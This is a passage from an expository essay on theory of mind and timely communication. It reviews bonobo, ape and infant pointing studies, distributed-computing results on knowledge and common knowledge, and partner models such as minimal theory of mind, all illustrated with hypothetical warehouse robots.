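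On this account, the bonobo points unless it recognises that its partner has seen the food. That is still an achievement if the bonobo really attributes knowledge and does not just react to the window. But it means that a sender can time its messages well by speaking unless it detects that its partner knows.

Townrow and Krupenye had argued against a similar explanation in their original article. They reasoned that if the bonobos pointed by default and held back only when they detected knowledge, they should have pointed often during familiarisation, and they didn't. This argument is weak because the partner saw where the food went in all the familiarisation trials, so a bonobo that pointed by default but held back for knowledgeable partners would also have pointed rarely.

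Royka and Santos proposed testing whether bonobos make positive predictions about ignorant partners. Unlike someone with no view of what a friend knows, someone who knows that the friend is ignorant expects him to ask questions or look for information, and would be surprised if he immediately got an unlikely answer right. Bonobos that make such predictions might therefore look surprised if an ignorant person found food on the first try when it could have been in any of fifty places. The bonobo in the arithmetic above has no view of what its partner knows, and gives every cup the same probability only because it lacks information. That is different from predicting that the partner will guess, though both might seem to involve expecting a low success rate. Only the prediction should lead the bonobo to expect its partner to look for clues first.

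In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) suggested that their results might already be partial evidence of a positive prediction. The bonobos may have pointed because they predicted that an ignorant partner was unlikely to find the food. Townrow and Krupenye also thought this explanation best fit other research, since several studies suggest that apes can track false beliefs, which likewise differ from reality. But they agreed that their experiment alone could not completely rule out Royka and Santos's explanation, and they endorsed the proposed tests.

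The concession matters because a bonobo could also regard success as unlikely without thinking about its partner at all. The argument from false beliefs is more promising. If apes can represent that somebody is mistaken, it would be odd if they couldn't represent that somebody doesn't know something. But this evidence is about what apes can do in general, and they might not have used the ability when they pointed at the cups.

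### What the bonobos may have learned beforehand

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, questioned whether the bonobos needed to attribute any mental state to their partner. Tauzin cited Dennett's requirement that such tests be new to the subject, so that it cannot rely on what earlier rewards have taught it. During familiarisation, the bonobos had learned that they would get the food without pointing. The knowledge trials looked almost the same, so the bonobos may have kept doing what had worked before.

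The ignorance trials looked different, and in them the bonobos got food only a third of the time if they did not point, which could have taught them to point. Years of dealing with humans might also have given them a habit of pointing, which familiarisation had broken only for situations where the partner watched.

Townrow and Krupenye reported no evidence of learning. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that the bonobos learned from rewards in the test trials, although 24 ignorance trials per animal might be too few to reveal gradual learning. It does not address what the bonobos learned during familiarisation or earlier in life.

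Tauzin's explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify what similarity led the bonobos to treat only the windowed barrier like familiarisation. The familiarisation trials had no barrier, so both the windowed and the opaque barrier were new. Perhaps the bonobos noticed that the partner could see the food, which would come close to attributing perception, part of a primitive theory of mind. Or perhaps they noticed only that they could see his face while the second person hid the food, and used that as a cue.

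Tauzin favoured his own experiments, in which apes had not adjusted their gestures to what a partner knew. In *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes* (2020), Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues tested bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. The apes pointed to request either a grape, which they preferred, or a slice of carrot. In one experiment, the grape was sometimes out of line with the hole they could point through. The apes then bent a finger towards it or pointed from behind the transparent panel in 39% of trials, but did this for the carrot in only 5%.

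Another experiment, with 19 apes, varied what the partner knew. An experimenter hid the grape and the carrot under two cups, one behind the other, and left. Then either she returned or a different experimenter, who had not seen the food hidden, came in. If the grape was under the far cup, an ordinary point could seem to indicate the carrot, so an ape allowing for this would point from the side or from above. The apes did this in 13% of trials when the grape was at the back, compared with 4% when it was at the front, but they did not do it significantly more often for the experimenter who had not seen the food hidden.

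This result conflicts less with the bonobo study than it seems to. Both experimenters in Leipzig waited for the ape to choose, so pointing was useful whatever they knew, whereas a knowledgeable partner in the bonobo study would find the food without help. The Leipzig apes therefore never had a reason not to point, like a robot whose partner always needs a warning. The Leipzig experiment instead tested whether the apes made an extra effort to make the gesture clear, which they seldom did for either experimenter. Tauzin and colleagues also suggested that the apes may have understood that an experimenter knew there was food under both cups, but not that she knew which food was where.

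Previous experience may have influenced the results of these tests, although Tauzin wrote in his letter that it could not have. All the apes in the first of the three Leipzig experiments had already learned to choose objects by pointing, and most of the apes in the later two had taken part in the first.

Infants did better in a similar task. Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024), in *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, tested 18-month-olds with a jumping wind-up toy and a plain block, each under its own cup. When an experimenter asked where "it" was, 48 infants pointed at the toy in 70% of trials if she had not seen where it went, and in 48% if she had. When the toy was behind the block, they also took care to point past the block more often if she had not seen where the toy went (37% of trials) than if she had (24%).

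Royka and Santos's objection applies to this comparison too. The ignorant experimenter had been out of the room, which would give even an infant with no view of what she knew a reason to point. But in another experiment, with 48 new infants, somebody swapped the toy and the block while the experimenter was away, so she came back with a false belief. These infants pointed at the toy in 75% of trials, compared with 51% when she had seen the swap.

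The comparison between the two groups is the most informative. With two cups, an ignorant experimenter should find the toy half the time, while a mistaken one should always choose the wrong cup. Pointing therefore helps the mistaken one twice as much, and the infants did point at the toy more often for her. An infant with no idea what the experimenter believed could not make this distinction. But the comparison was exploratory and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the two groups were different infants in experiments of different lengths.

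Tauzin concluded that only humans may be able to adjust their communication to what a partner knows. This goes beyond the evidence, because the tasks for infants and apes differed in more than the species tested. The infants were answering another human's question about a toy, whereas the apes were requesting food from a member of another species. Decades of studies had also suggested that chimpanzees could not use a helpful human's pointing to find hidden food. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026), nine chimpanzees succeeded when the experimenter also called their name and made chimpanzee food calls, but failed without these sounds. That experiment tested apes as receivers, not senders, but it gives a reason to be careful with such failures, because a failure to engage an animal's attention can look like a lack of understanding.

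As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the bonobo pointing study. The closest follow-up involved Kanzi, one of its three subjects. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye found that he could identify the location of pretend objects, such as imaginary juice. This supports the idea that a bonobo can represent something that differs from reality, which attributing a false belief would require. It does not show that he attributed a mental state to his partner when he pointed. Kanzi had spent his whole life in research facilities, and in National Geographic's *Can bonobos use their imagination?*, the psychologist Natalie Awad Schwob said she would like to see data from apes with a more typical upbringing.

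### Unknown and ignorant partners in the warehouse

The same dispute that arises about the bonobos arises about the warehouse robots. Let p again be "the aisle is blocked", and let ¬ mean "not". Robot A attributes ignorance to robot B if K<sub>A</sub>(¬K<sub>B</sub>(p)) is true, meaning that A knows B does not know p. A has no view if it knows neither that B knows p nor that B doesn't.

A could keep a list of the robots that have passed the pallet or acknowledged a warning, and warn any robot that is not on it. This would be enough for timely warnings, but the list could not record that a robot is ignorant. It would omit both a robot that has been charging in full view of A since before the pallet fell and a robot that A has never seen.

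The estimator can give these robots different values of u, the probability of being unaware of the pallet. A might set u at 0.95 for the robot that has been charging and default to 0.5 for the one it has never seen. If, as before, each robot has an even chance of needing the aisle and a warning saves 60 seconds, the expected savings are 28.5 and 15 seconds. If sending a message takes 5 seconds, A warns both robots, and its messages do not show that its estimates differ. If it takes 20 seconds, A warns only the robot that has been charging.

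Pointing takes bonobos little effort, so they may have been in the same position as a robot whose messages use few resources. But a difference that appeared when messages used more resources would not prove that A attributes ignorance to B, because a programmer could get the same behaviour with a rule that gives priority to robots that are charging. Better evidence would be A using the information in other ways, such as to predict that B will check the ceiling camera before entering the aisle. A could not base that prediction on a missing entry in a list.

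## What acting on time implies about knowledge

To time its warnings well, robot A needs some information about robot B. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together by exchanging messages, have formalized this idea as a theorem. The theorem is the best formal support for the claim that timely communication amounts to theory of mind, because it applies to any agent that acts only under a certain condition, however it is built. But it concerns a technical kind of knowledge that even a very simple device can have.

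### Information-based knowledge

Engineers often say that a computer "knows" its message has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses (1990) gave this use of "knows" an exact meaning in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They observed that such talk guided the design of systems but did not appear in the formal proofs.

The definition starts from the set of all possible runs of a system. A run is one complete history, such as one way a day in the warehouse could go, and a point is a moment in a run. At each point, every agent has a local state, which is the information it can use to decide what to do, such as the contents of its memory. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. An agent knows a fact at a point if the fact is true at every point it cannot distinguish from that one.

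What an agent knows therefore depends on which runs are possible. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives an example in which Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has the message if messages always take exactly one step, but not if messages can get lost, even though the same things happened in both cases.

In another of his examples, four agents in a row each start with a number, and agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 1 has 75, and agent 2 reports 100. If each agent, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, agent 1 knows from this one message that the largest number is 100. If there might be a fifth agent, agent 1 could collect all four numbers and still not know the largest.

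### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

According to Moses's principle, if a fact must be true whenever an agent performs some action, then the agent must know that fact whenever it performs the action. Suppose a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers with enough money. A machine loses its connection to the bank and refuses Alice, who has enough money. The bank's rule is only about her balance, but the machine cannot reliably follow it without knowing that balance.

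To prove this, suppose an agent acts at some point without knowing that the condition holds. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point, indistinguishable to the agent, where the condition is false. The agent's local state is the same at both points, so it also acts at the second point, where the condition is false. This contradicts the assumption that the condition is necessary for the action.

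The proof assumes that an agent's local state determines whether the agent acts. Moses calls such actions "conscious", though the term has nothing to do with awareness. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to act may act at one of two points it cannot distinguish and not at the other. The same can happen in an asynchronous system, where an agent may not control when it moves. Moses notes that variants of the theorem cover asynchronous systems and agents whose local state does not determine their choices.

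The condition must also hold every time the agent acts. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) studies what follows if it only has to hold with high probability. In one example, Alice and Bob should fire together, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages. He fires if at least one arrives, but first sends her a reply saying whether he will. Alice fires regardless of his reply. Bob fires with her 99% of the time, which meets a target of 95%, but when a "no" gets through, she fires while certain that he won't.

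Zamir and Moses proved that the agent's average degree of belief in the condition when it acts must equal the probability that the condition holds. The theorem applies only if the condition is independent of the action in a certain sense, which seems to be so in most practical cases. Alice hears "yes" 89.1% of the time, and is then certain that Bob will fire. She hears "no" 0.9% of the time, and is then certain that he won't. In the remaining 10% she hears nothing, and her degree of belief that he will fire is 0.99. Her average degree of belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.99, as the theorem requires. The theorem also implies that an agent whose condition holds 99% of the time must be at least 90% confident on at least 90% of the occasions when it acts.

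If an agent's sensors and memory can fail in arbitrary ways, it can never know that any event took place, because it cannot rule out that everything in its records is fake. *Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) therefore uses belief, a weaker condition that Moses had proposed earlier. Robot A believes that a pallet has fallen if it knows that, provided its own equipment is working correctly, a pallet has fallen. A robot whose equipment works will still be right when it acts on such a belief.

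### Acting in order

Suppose B takes a detour only after A has warned it, and A sends a warning only if a pallet has fallen. By the principle, B must know that A has sent the warning. A could send it only if A knew about the pallet, so B also knows that A knew.

Moses proved this for any number of agents acting in a fixed order. If q is a necessary condition for the first action, the third agent can act only if K<sub>3</sub>(K<sub>2</sub>(K<sub>1</sub>(q))) holds, and each further agent adds a layer. Besides the assumption about local states, the theorem requires that every agent remembers having acted and that q, once true, stays true. "A pallet has fallen today" stays true, but "the aisle is blocked" might not, because somebody may clear the aisle.

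In an asynchronous system, agents can gain such nested knowledge of a new fact only through a chain of messages that passes through them in the right order. Agents with clocks can also learn from not receiving a message. In the example with the four numbers, suppose every message takes one step, agent 1 knows nobody is more than three steps away, and agents forward a number only if it is larger than any they have sent before. If agent 1 has heard of no number above 100 by time 3, it knows that 100 is the largest.

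K<sub>B</sub>(K<sub>A</sub>(q)) means that B knows that A knows q, so it has the form of a first-order attribution. But B can satisfy it with a fixed table that links a high tone to a detour, which is what the learners with urns eventually acquire. As long as A plays the tone only when it has seen a pallet, B knows that A knows q without storing anything about A.

### Acting at the same moment

Suppose two robots must lift the ends of a long crate at exactly the same moment, and only if the floor is clear. Each must know that the floor is clear. Since A lifts only when B does, B's knowing this is also a necessary condition for A's action, so A must know that B knows. The same is true of B, and every new layer of knowledge becomes a condition for the other robot's action. Moses concluded that agents can act simultaneously only if they have common knowledge of the conditions for acting, meaning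 that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

Common knowledge can be impossible to achieve. In a well-known problem, two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger the enemy may capture. The first general proposes dawn but won't attack without confirmation. The second sends a confirmation but can't tell whether it arrived, so he needs one in return, and the exchange never ends.

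Halpern and Moses prove that no scheme works. Suppose the generals could attack after some number of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if that message didn't arrive, so it was unnecessary. Repeating this argument removes every message, but generals who have received no messages don't attack. More generally, if any message can get lost, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become common knowledge anyway.

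The generals can do better if they accept a small risk of attacking alone. Varghese and Lynch found a method that uses random numbers to reduce the chance of disagreement to 1 in R after R rounds of messages, or 10% after ten rounds. Each general tracks a number called its information level. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) proved that this number corresponds to a finite depth of knowledge about knowledge, and that no method can make disagreement less likely.

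### The car wash

Warnings rarely require agents to act at exactly the same time, since B can turn round at any point before it reaches the aisle. In *Timely Common Knowledge*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2013) worked out what agents must know when each has to act within certain time limits of the others. In their example of a robotic car wash, one robot washes the left side of a car in 4 minutes, an older robot washes the right side in 6, and a third dries the car. Drying can start only when both sides are clean, but it must start within 5 minutes of when the first washer finishes, or the water may leave stains.

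The washers therefore have to finish within 5 minutes of each other. If they start at times l and r, they finish at l + 4 and r + 6, so l − r must be between −3 and 7. The table gives all the limits.

| Robot starting now | When the left washer must start | When the right washer must start | When the dryer must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left washer | now | from 7 minutes ago to 3 minutes from now | 4 to 9 minutes from now |
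| Right washer | from 3 minutes ago to 7 minutes from now | now | 6 to 11 minutes from now |
| Dryer | 4 to 9 minutes ago | 6 to 11 minutes ago | now |

Each robot can start only if it knows that the car has arrived and that the others will keep to these limits. But the others can start only if they know the same about it, so the robots' conditions refer to one another:

- The left washer must know that the car is here, that the right washer's condition will hold no later than 3 minutes from now, and that the dryer's will hold no later than 9 minutes from now.
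- The right washer must know that the car is here, that the left washer's condition will hold no later than 7 minutes from now, and that the dryer's will hold no later than 11 minutes from now.
- The dryer must know that the car is here, that the left washer's condition held at least 4 minutes ago, and that the right washer's held at least 6 minutes ago.

These requirements have more than one solution, including one in which no robot ever starts. Timely common knowledge is the most permissive solution, known in mathematics as a greatest fixed point. It consists of three conditions, one for each robot, that may become true at different times. Like common knowledge, it nests endlessly. The left washer knows that within 3 minutes the right washer will know that, within 7 minutes of that moment, the left washer will know, and so on.

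Gonczarowski and Moses proved that timely common knowledge characterises tasks in which an event must trigger one response from each agent, with limits on the time between responses. An agent can respond correctly only once its own condition for timely common knowledge holds. Conversely, if the agents' observations and messages always produce timely common knowledge after the event, the agents can solve the task by each responding as soon as its condition holds. No solution that uses the same observations and messages is faster.

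This is sometimes easy to achieve. Suppose each robot notices a new car within 2 minutes of its arrival but cannot tell whether the others have noticed it. The right washer can start at once, while the left washer waits 2 minutes and the dryer waits 8. Both sides will then be clean between 6 and 8 minutes after the car arrives, and drying will start between 8 and 10 minutes after, so a clean side never waits more than 4 minutes. The robots have timely common knowledge even though, as Gonczarowski and Moses point out, the car's arrival might never become common knowledge. The robots don't exchange messages or watch each other. They know about each other only from the timetable and the 2-minute limit, which rule out every run in which another robot starts at the wrong time.

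The same approach works for ordinary messages. In *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023), Gonczarowski and Moses redefined common knowledge in terms of what people know when certain events occur, rather than what they know at a single moment. Suppose a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to deliver a note and always arrives. Under the new definition, what the note says is common knowledge between the sender when she releases the bird and the recipient when it lands. They might never have common knowledge of it under the traditional definition, even if the only uncertainty were whether delivery takes one second or two.

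These results also show that partners can work as a team without a mutual belief about their goal, which theories of teamwork such as Levesque and colleagues' had required. In an example from *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023), a general sets traps behind an enemy camp, leaves a soldier to brief a second general, and moves on. The next morning she receives a false report that the second general has been captured. He arrives at noon, attacks, and wins because of the traps. The two generals never have a common belief, because he doesn't know the enemy is there until noon, and by then she no longer expects him. They succeed because each has the right beliefs when they act.

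### What robot A must know to warn B

The principle can also be applied to warnings between robots, which Moses did not discuss. Let p again be "the aisle is blocked". The announcer's warnings have to be true, so p is a necessary condition for sending one. A must therefore know p, but it doesn't need to know anything about B.

If A may warn B only when B does not know about the pallet, A has to know that B does not know. In symbols, K<sub>A</sub>(¬K<sub>B</sub>(p)) must be true, which is the formula for attributing ignorance. If the warning must also arrive while B can still turn round, A has to know that it will. A could never know this on a radio link with no limit on delays, so a robot that strictly obeyed the rule would never send a warning.

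A different rule would require A to warn B whenever B does not know about the pallet. Under this rule, once A has seen the pallet, it can stay silent only if it knows that B knows. The announcer obeys the rule by never staying silent. Royka and Santos's bonobo, which points unless it recognises that its partner has seen the food, would obey it too, without needing to know that its partner is ignorant.

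The table compares the two rules in a case where robots learn about the pallet only by driving past it or hearing from A, nobody clears it, and A has seen it but has not yet sent a warning.

| Situation | Does B know? | What A knows about B | If A must warn only an unaware B, can it warn? | If A must warn every unaware B, can it stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B drove past the pallet in A's view | Yes | B knows | No | Yes |
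| B has been charging in A's view since before the pallet fell | No | B does not know | Yes | No |
| B is out of view and has not passed the pallet | No | Nothing either way | No | No |
| B drove past the pallet while A was looking elsewhere | Yes | Nothing either way | No | No |

A cannot distinguish the last two situations, so it cannot satisfy both rules. Warning B may be needless, and staying silent may leave B uninformed. A sender with perfect timing would therefore always have to know whether its partner knows. This result strongly supports the claim because it holds for every possible design.

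Real robots make mistakes, and the estimator's rule allows for them by weighing a message's expected benefit against its drawbacks. If B must be unaware on at least 90% of the occasions when A warns it, Zamir and Moses's theorem implies that A's degree of belief that B is unaware must average at least 0.9 when A sends a warning. But the announcer also meets this standard in a warehouse where B is unaware 90% of the time whatever A has seen. Its degree of belief is always 0.9, because robots in its position would be right 90% of the time if they took B to be unaware.

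### How little the knower needs

Moses describes his definition of knowledge as "completely external". An analyst looks at all the possible runs and works out what each agent knows, and the agent need not compute or store any representation of what it knows. Moses gives the example of a bedside lamp. When its switch is off, the switch knows that the lamp is not lit. If the bulb can burn out, however, a switch that is on does not know that the lamp is lit. He also mentions a jellyfish that never stings itself, so its stinging cells must know, when they sting, that they are not touching its own body.

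Under this definition, an agent also knows everything that is true at every point of every run, even if its local state never changes. The lamp switch therefore knows every theorem of arithmetic. Halpern and Moses acknowledged that the definition ignores an agent's computing power and that other definitions suit some purposes better.

Under the photocell rule, A warns B when B's lamp is lit and B has not passed the pallet. Suppose the lamp lights only when B is about to enter the aisle, A records every robot that passes, and B has no other way of learning about the pallet. Then A knows where B is going and that B does not know about the pallet, so the rule meets the requirement for attributing ignorance. If a third robot that could tell B about the pallet by radio joins the fleet, A no longer knows that B is ignorant, although nothing inside A has changed.

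The principle therefore proves that a sender that communicates at the right time carries information about its partner, but not that the sender represents its partner's knowledge or could use the information for anything except sending. Whether knowledge that only an analyst ascribes to the sender should count as theory of mind depends on the standard of evidence.

The principle also cannot express false beliefs, because an agent can know only what is true. The logic can express that Sally does not know where her marble is, but the same is true of someone who has never seen it. The belief operator that Kuznets uses comes closer, because a faulty agent can believe something false. A similar operator could describe a robot with an outdated map, which knows that if nothing has fallen since nine o'clock, the aisle is clear. But A does not need to know about this mistaken belief to obey any of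 the rules above.

### Factive theory of mind

Some researchers argue that attributing knowledge and ignorance is enough for theory of mind. Philosophers call knowing and seeing factive states because nobody can know or see something that is not so, whereas believing and guessing are non-factive. Nagel (2017) argues in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution* that this contrast matters more for attributing mental states than the contrast between accurate and inaccurate ones.

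In *Factive Theory of Mind*, Phillips and Norby require that an agent track what another agent understands about the world and keep that separate from its own understanding. They compare this to having two maps. If A's own map shows the pallet, A can represent B's ignorance by making a copy without the pallet. A then uses the copy to predict B and the full map to choose its own route. The copy can leave things out but cannot contradict the original. Phillips and Norby think representing contradictions is a general ability that people also need for thinking about how things might have turned out, so they see no reason to make it part of the test for theory of mind.

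Phillips and Norby's evidence includes an experiment by Santos and colleagues with free-ranging macaques. A man put a grape in each of two boxes with bells on their lids, but the bells on only one box rang. When he hid his face, 12 of 14 monkeys tried to steal from the silent box. When he watched, 11 of 16 chose the noisy one. Phillips and Norby infer that the monkeys kept track of what the man would notice. They stress that each monkey had only one attempt, which rules out learning during the experiment, though not habits formed over years of living near people.

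Factive theory of mind, like information-based knowledge, covers knowledge and ignorance but not false belief. Unlike information-based knowledge, Phillips and Norby's notion requires something inside the agent. The car-wash robots know a great deal about one another in Moses's sense, but none of them has a second map. A robot that uses its record of passing robots only to trigger its radio doesn't have one either. The estimator would have factive theory of mind if it used what it had recorded about B to predict B's route while planning its own route from everything it knew.

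If A's map for B leaves out the pallet, that could mean that B does not know about the pallet or that A has no view on whether B does. Phillips and Norby offer a solution to a related problem, how to represent somebody who knows more than you do. If B has seen where a crate is and A hasn't, A can keep a set of possible maps for B, each with the crate in a different place. In the same way, A could represent having no view by keeping two maps for B, one with the pallet and one without.

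They also propose a test, the diverse-knowledge task. The subject can see into two rooms with two boxes each, while another agent can see into only the second room. A banana goes into one box in each room. The subject should expect the other agent to choose the right box in the second room, but have no expectation about its choice in the first. When choosing for itself, the subject should pick the right box in both rooms. A single map cannot produce both sets of answers. But Royka and Santos would also predict no expectation about the first room if the subject had no view of what the other agent knows, so the task is a better test of separate maps than of attributing ignorance.

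An agent with only a factive theory of mind would make some mistakes in the warehouse. Suppose B checks the ceiling camera when it has no information about an aisle, but drives straight in when its map shows the aisle as clear. A can represent only that B does not know about the pallet, so it cannot predict whether B will check. A can warn B in either case if messages take little effort, but if they take a lot, A needs to know whether B is uninformed and will find out for itself, or is mistaken and will not check.

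## How much of a partner an agent needs to model

The detail an agent needs in its partner model depends on what it has to predict. The table lists four partner models, ordered by how much robot A stores about robot B.

| Partner model | What A stores about B | What A can predict | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | Whether B has seen or heard about the pallet | Whether B needs a warning | Somebody moves the pallet after B has seen it |
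| Registration | Where B last came across the pallet | Which aisle B will avoid, even if B is wrong | B mistakes one object for another |
| Probabilities of beliefs and goals | How likely each combination of belief and goal is | How likely B is to take each route | B acts for a reason that A has not considered |
| Nested model | How B models A | How B will interpret A's message or silence | B reasons less deeply than A assumes |

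### One flag per fact

People adjust what they say to what a listener already knows. Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, proposed that a "one-bit" model of the listener can be enough for this, with the speaker tracking only whether the listener has heard the story before.

Twenty people watched a three-minute Road Runner cartoon and told the story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. The two retellings differed only in whether the listener had already heard the story. Speakers mentioned about two fewer of 85 listed events to the listener who had heard it than to the new listener, and used 0.9 fewer words per event. They did not significantly shorten the story for the new listener compared with the first telling, so repetition alone does not explain the difference.

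Galati and Brennan then cut identical words out of the recordings and asked forty other people to rate how clear they sounded. The words averaged 3.38 out of 5 in retellings to the same listener and 3.67 in retellings to the new one. These effects are small, but they suggest that the flag influenced even how speakers pronounced words.

The flag takes little effort to use because the speaker can set it before starting to talk. Keeping track of which phrases each listener has heard is harder. One speaker told the first listener that "the rock backfires", told the second that it "ricochets back into him", and then used the first phrase again with the first listener. Galati and Brennan found only modest evidence that speakers did this in general, and suggested that it would overload their memory. Horton and Gerrig doubt that speakers need a special record of shared information. They argue that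 common ground emerges from ordinary memory, so a familiar listener's presence might remind the speaker of what they have already discussed.

A flag is useful only if it records the right fact. In Galati and Brennan's experiment, everyone who knew the story had heard it from the speaker, so the flag could have recorded either "she knows this" or "I have told her this". A robot that recorded only its own warnings would needlessly warn a partner that had already driven past the pallet.

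An agent may need to model whether its partner took part in a conversation, not just whether the partner heard it. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), people described unusual figures to one partner and then to another. Their descriptions became shorter during the first conversation. Speakers kept using the short versions if the second partner had silently taken part in that conversation, but treated a partner who had only overheard it much like one who knew nothing.

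### Minimal theory of mind

Suppose B sees the pallet in aisle three and leaves to charge. While B is away, a forklift pushes the pallet into aisle four. A's flag shows that B has seen the pallet, so A stays silent, and B avoids aisle three and drives into aisle four. To prevent this, A must store where B last saw the pallet.

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, designed a partner model around records of this kind. It has four principles:

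1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals. The goal is the outcome that the movements occur to bring about, so an observer can recognise it without attributing an intention.
2. An agent cannot act on an object that it has not encountered. To encounter an object is to have it in one's "field", which covers roughly what is close enough, well lit and not behind a barrier.
3. An agent registers an object at the place where it last encountered it. To succeed in an action directed at the object, it must have registered the object's actual location.
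4. An agent acts as if the object were where it registers it, even if the object has moved.

In the warehouse, A would store that B registers the pallet in aisle three. The third principle lets A predict that B will fail to steer round the pallet, and the fourth lets A predict which way B will go.

An experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello helps to separate the third and fourth principles, which are easy to confuse. A low-ranking chimpanzee watched food being hidden. In one condition, a dominant rival did not see this. In the other, the rival saw the food hidden but did not see it moved later to a new place. In both conditions, the low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often than when the rival had seen everything. The second principle can explain only the first condition, because in the second the rival had encountered the food. The third principle can explain both, because the chimpanzee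 only had to predict that the rival would not find the food, not where the rival would look. The result is therefore compatible with Call and Tomasello's later view that there was no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

Predicting where somebody will look for an object requires the fourth principle. In an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, infants saw an adult watch a piece of melon go into one box. The melon then moved to another box while the adult was away. How long the infants looked at different outcomes suggested that they expected the adult to reach into the first box. Butterfill and Apperly argue that registration would be enough to pass such a test, which many researchers had treated as proof of having the concept of belief. They do not claim to know what infants or chimpanzees represent.

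They compare this to avoiding food that smells bad. Someone who doesn't know what a toxin is can avoid many poisons this way, but will eat one that has no smell. Registration fails in a similarly predictable way, because it links an agent, an object and a place but leaves out how the agent thinks of the object. Suppose crate 7 is at the loading dock with one side mislabeled "12", and B drives past that side. A stores that B registers crate 7 at the dock, so when B gets an order to fetch crate 7, A expects it to go straight there and stays silent. But B thinks the crate at the dock is crate 12 and searches the rest of the building.

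People's quick reactions may have the same limit. In experiments, the eye movements of three-year-olds and adults reflected another person's false belief about whether an object exists, but not a false belief about which object it is. In *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Low, Apperly and colleagues explain such contrasts by proposing that people have an efficient system, shared by infants, that uses a minimal model, and a flexible system that develops later and represents beliefs in full.

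Reaction times also fit this proposal. In one experiment, adults took longer to locate a ball when an onlooker who was irrelevant to the task had a false belief about where it was, so they seem to have tracked the belief automatically. In another, adults were slower to answer unexpected questions about somebody's belief than questions about reality, as if they had to work the belief out. Michael and Christensen objected that infants understand others too flexibly for the minimal account to explain. In *Goal ascription in minimal mindreading*, Butterfill and Apperly replied that the minimal system is compatible with increasingly sophisticated behaviour that also draws on general knowledge.

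A robot could also keep registrations for the whole fleet and save slower reasoning for doubtful cases. Its registrations would do more than a cue rule like the photocell's, which only triggers the radio. A can use one entry to predict where B will search, what it will avoid and whether it will succeed. Butterfill and Apperly note that their model does not count as theory of mind if the term requires representing representations. The model meets another well-known definition, but only if it includes the fourth principle. That definition requires an internal variable that stands between many observations and many predictions and has some of the causal roles of a mental state. Registration is therefore a good candidate for a primitive theory of mind, and a more demanding one than a flag.

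### Common ground in place of modelling

An agent can sometimes anticipate its partner without storing anything about what the partner has seen. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road each keep to the correct side and rarely think about what the other believes. They rely on common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. A driver starts to wonder what the other knows or wants only when the other is on the wrong side.

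Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn simulated this in *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* with a cooperative card game called The Game. Two players try to place 98 numbered cards on four piles, some counting up and some down. They may not tell each other what they hold. If the top card of a rising pile is 57 and one player adds 60, the partner can no longer play its 59 there. Players must play two or more cards per turn, so each has to judge how quickly to play and how much room to leave the other.

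The simulated players weighed the benefit of playing a card now against a number called eagerness, which they adjusted after watching their partner. Once the partner's behaviour had stopped changing and a player's own adjustments no longer affected the score, the player treated common ground as reached and stopped adjusting.

Pairs eventually scored between 87 and 90 points, and their scores held steady after the players stopped adjusting. Players that adapted to each other did better than self-centred ones, though the reported statistics imply a gap of only about 2.6 points. Pairs drifted back to self-centred play slowly if one player wrongly assumed common ground, and quickly if both did. They could recover only by modelling each other again.

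Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that common ground lets agents skip the effort of modelling their partner. But the model these agents gave up consisted mainly of one adjustable number and did not represent the partner's cards or beliefs. The simulation therefore shows that two agents can stop adapting once they suit each other, not that common ground can replace reasoning about what a partner knows.

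Robots, too, can assume common ground too early. Suppose robot A has learned that robot B comes through aisle three every hour, and times its warnings by the clock. The warnings will be timely until a dispatcher changes B's schedule. A will learn of the change only if it keeps checking something about B, such as how often B replies that it was not near the aisle.

### Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

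A flag, a registration and a routine are all of limited use if A has not been able to watch what B has seen. But A may still be able to watch what B does. Suppose A starts out thinking that B is equally likely to be ignorant of the pallet or informed about it, and then sees B turn towards the blocked aisle. If B is ignorant, the probability of this turn is 0.8. If B is informed, it is only 0.1, perhaps because B sometimes has business at the mouth of the aisle. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is ignorant is now

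(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

Had B turned away, the same calculation would have given 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18.

This method is called Bayesian theory of mind, or inverse planning. In planning, an agent uses its beliefs and goals to choose actions. The observer works backwards from those actions to infer the beliefs and goals that would make them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed influential computer models of this kind.

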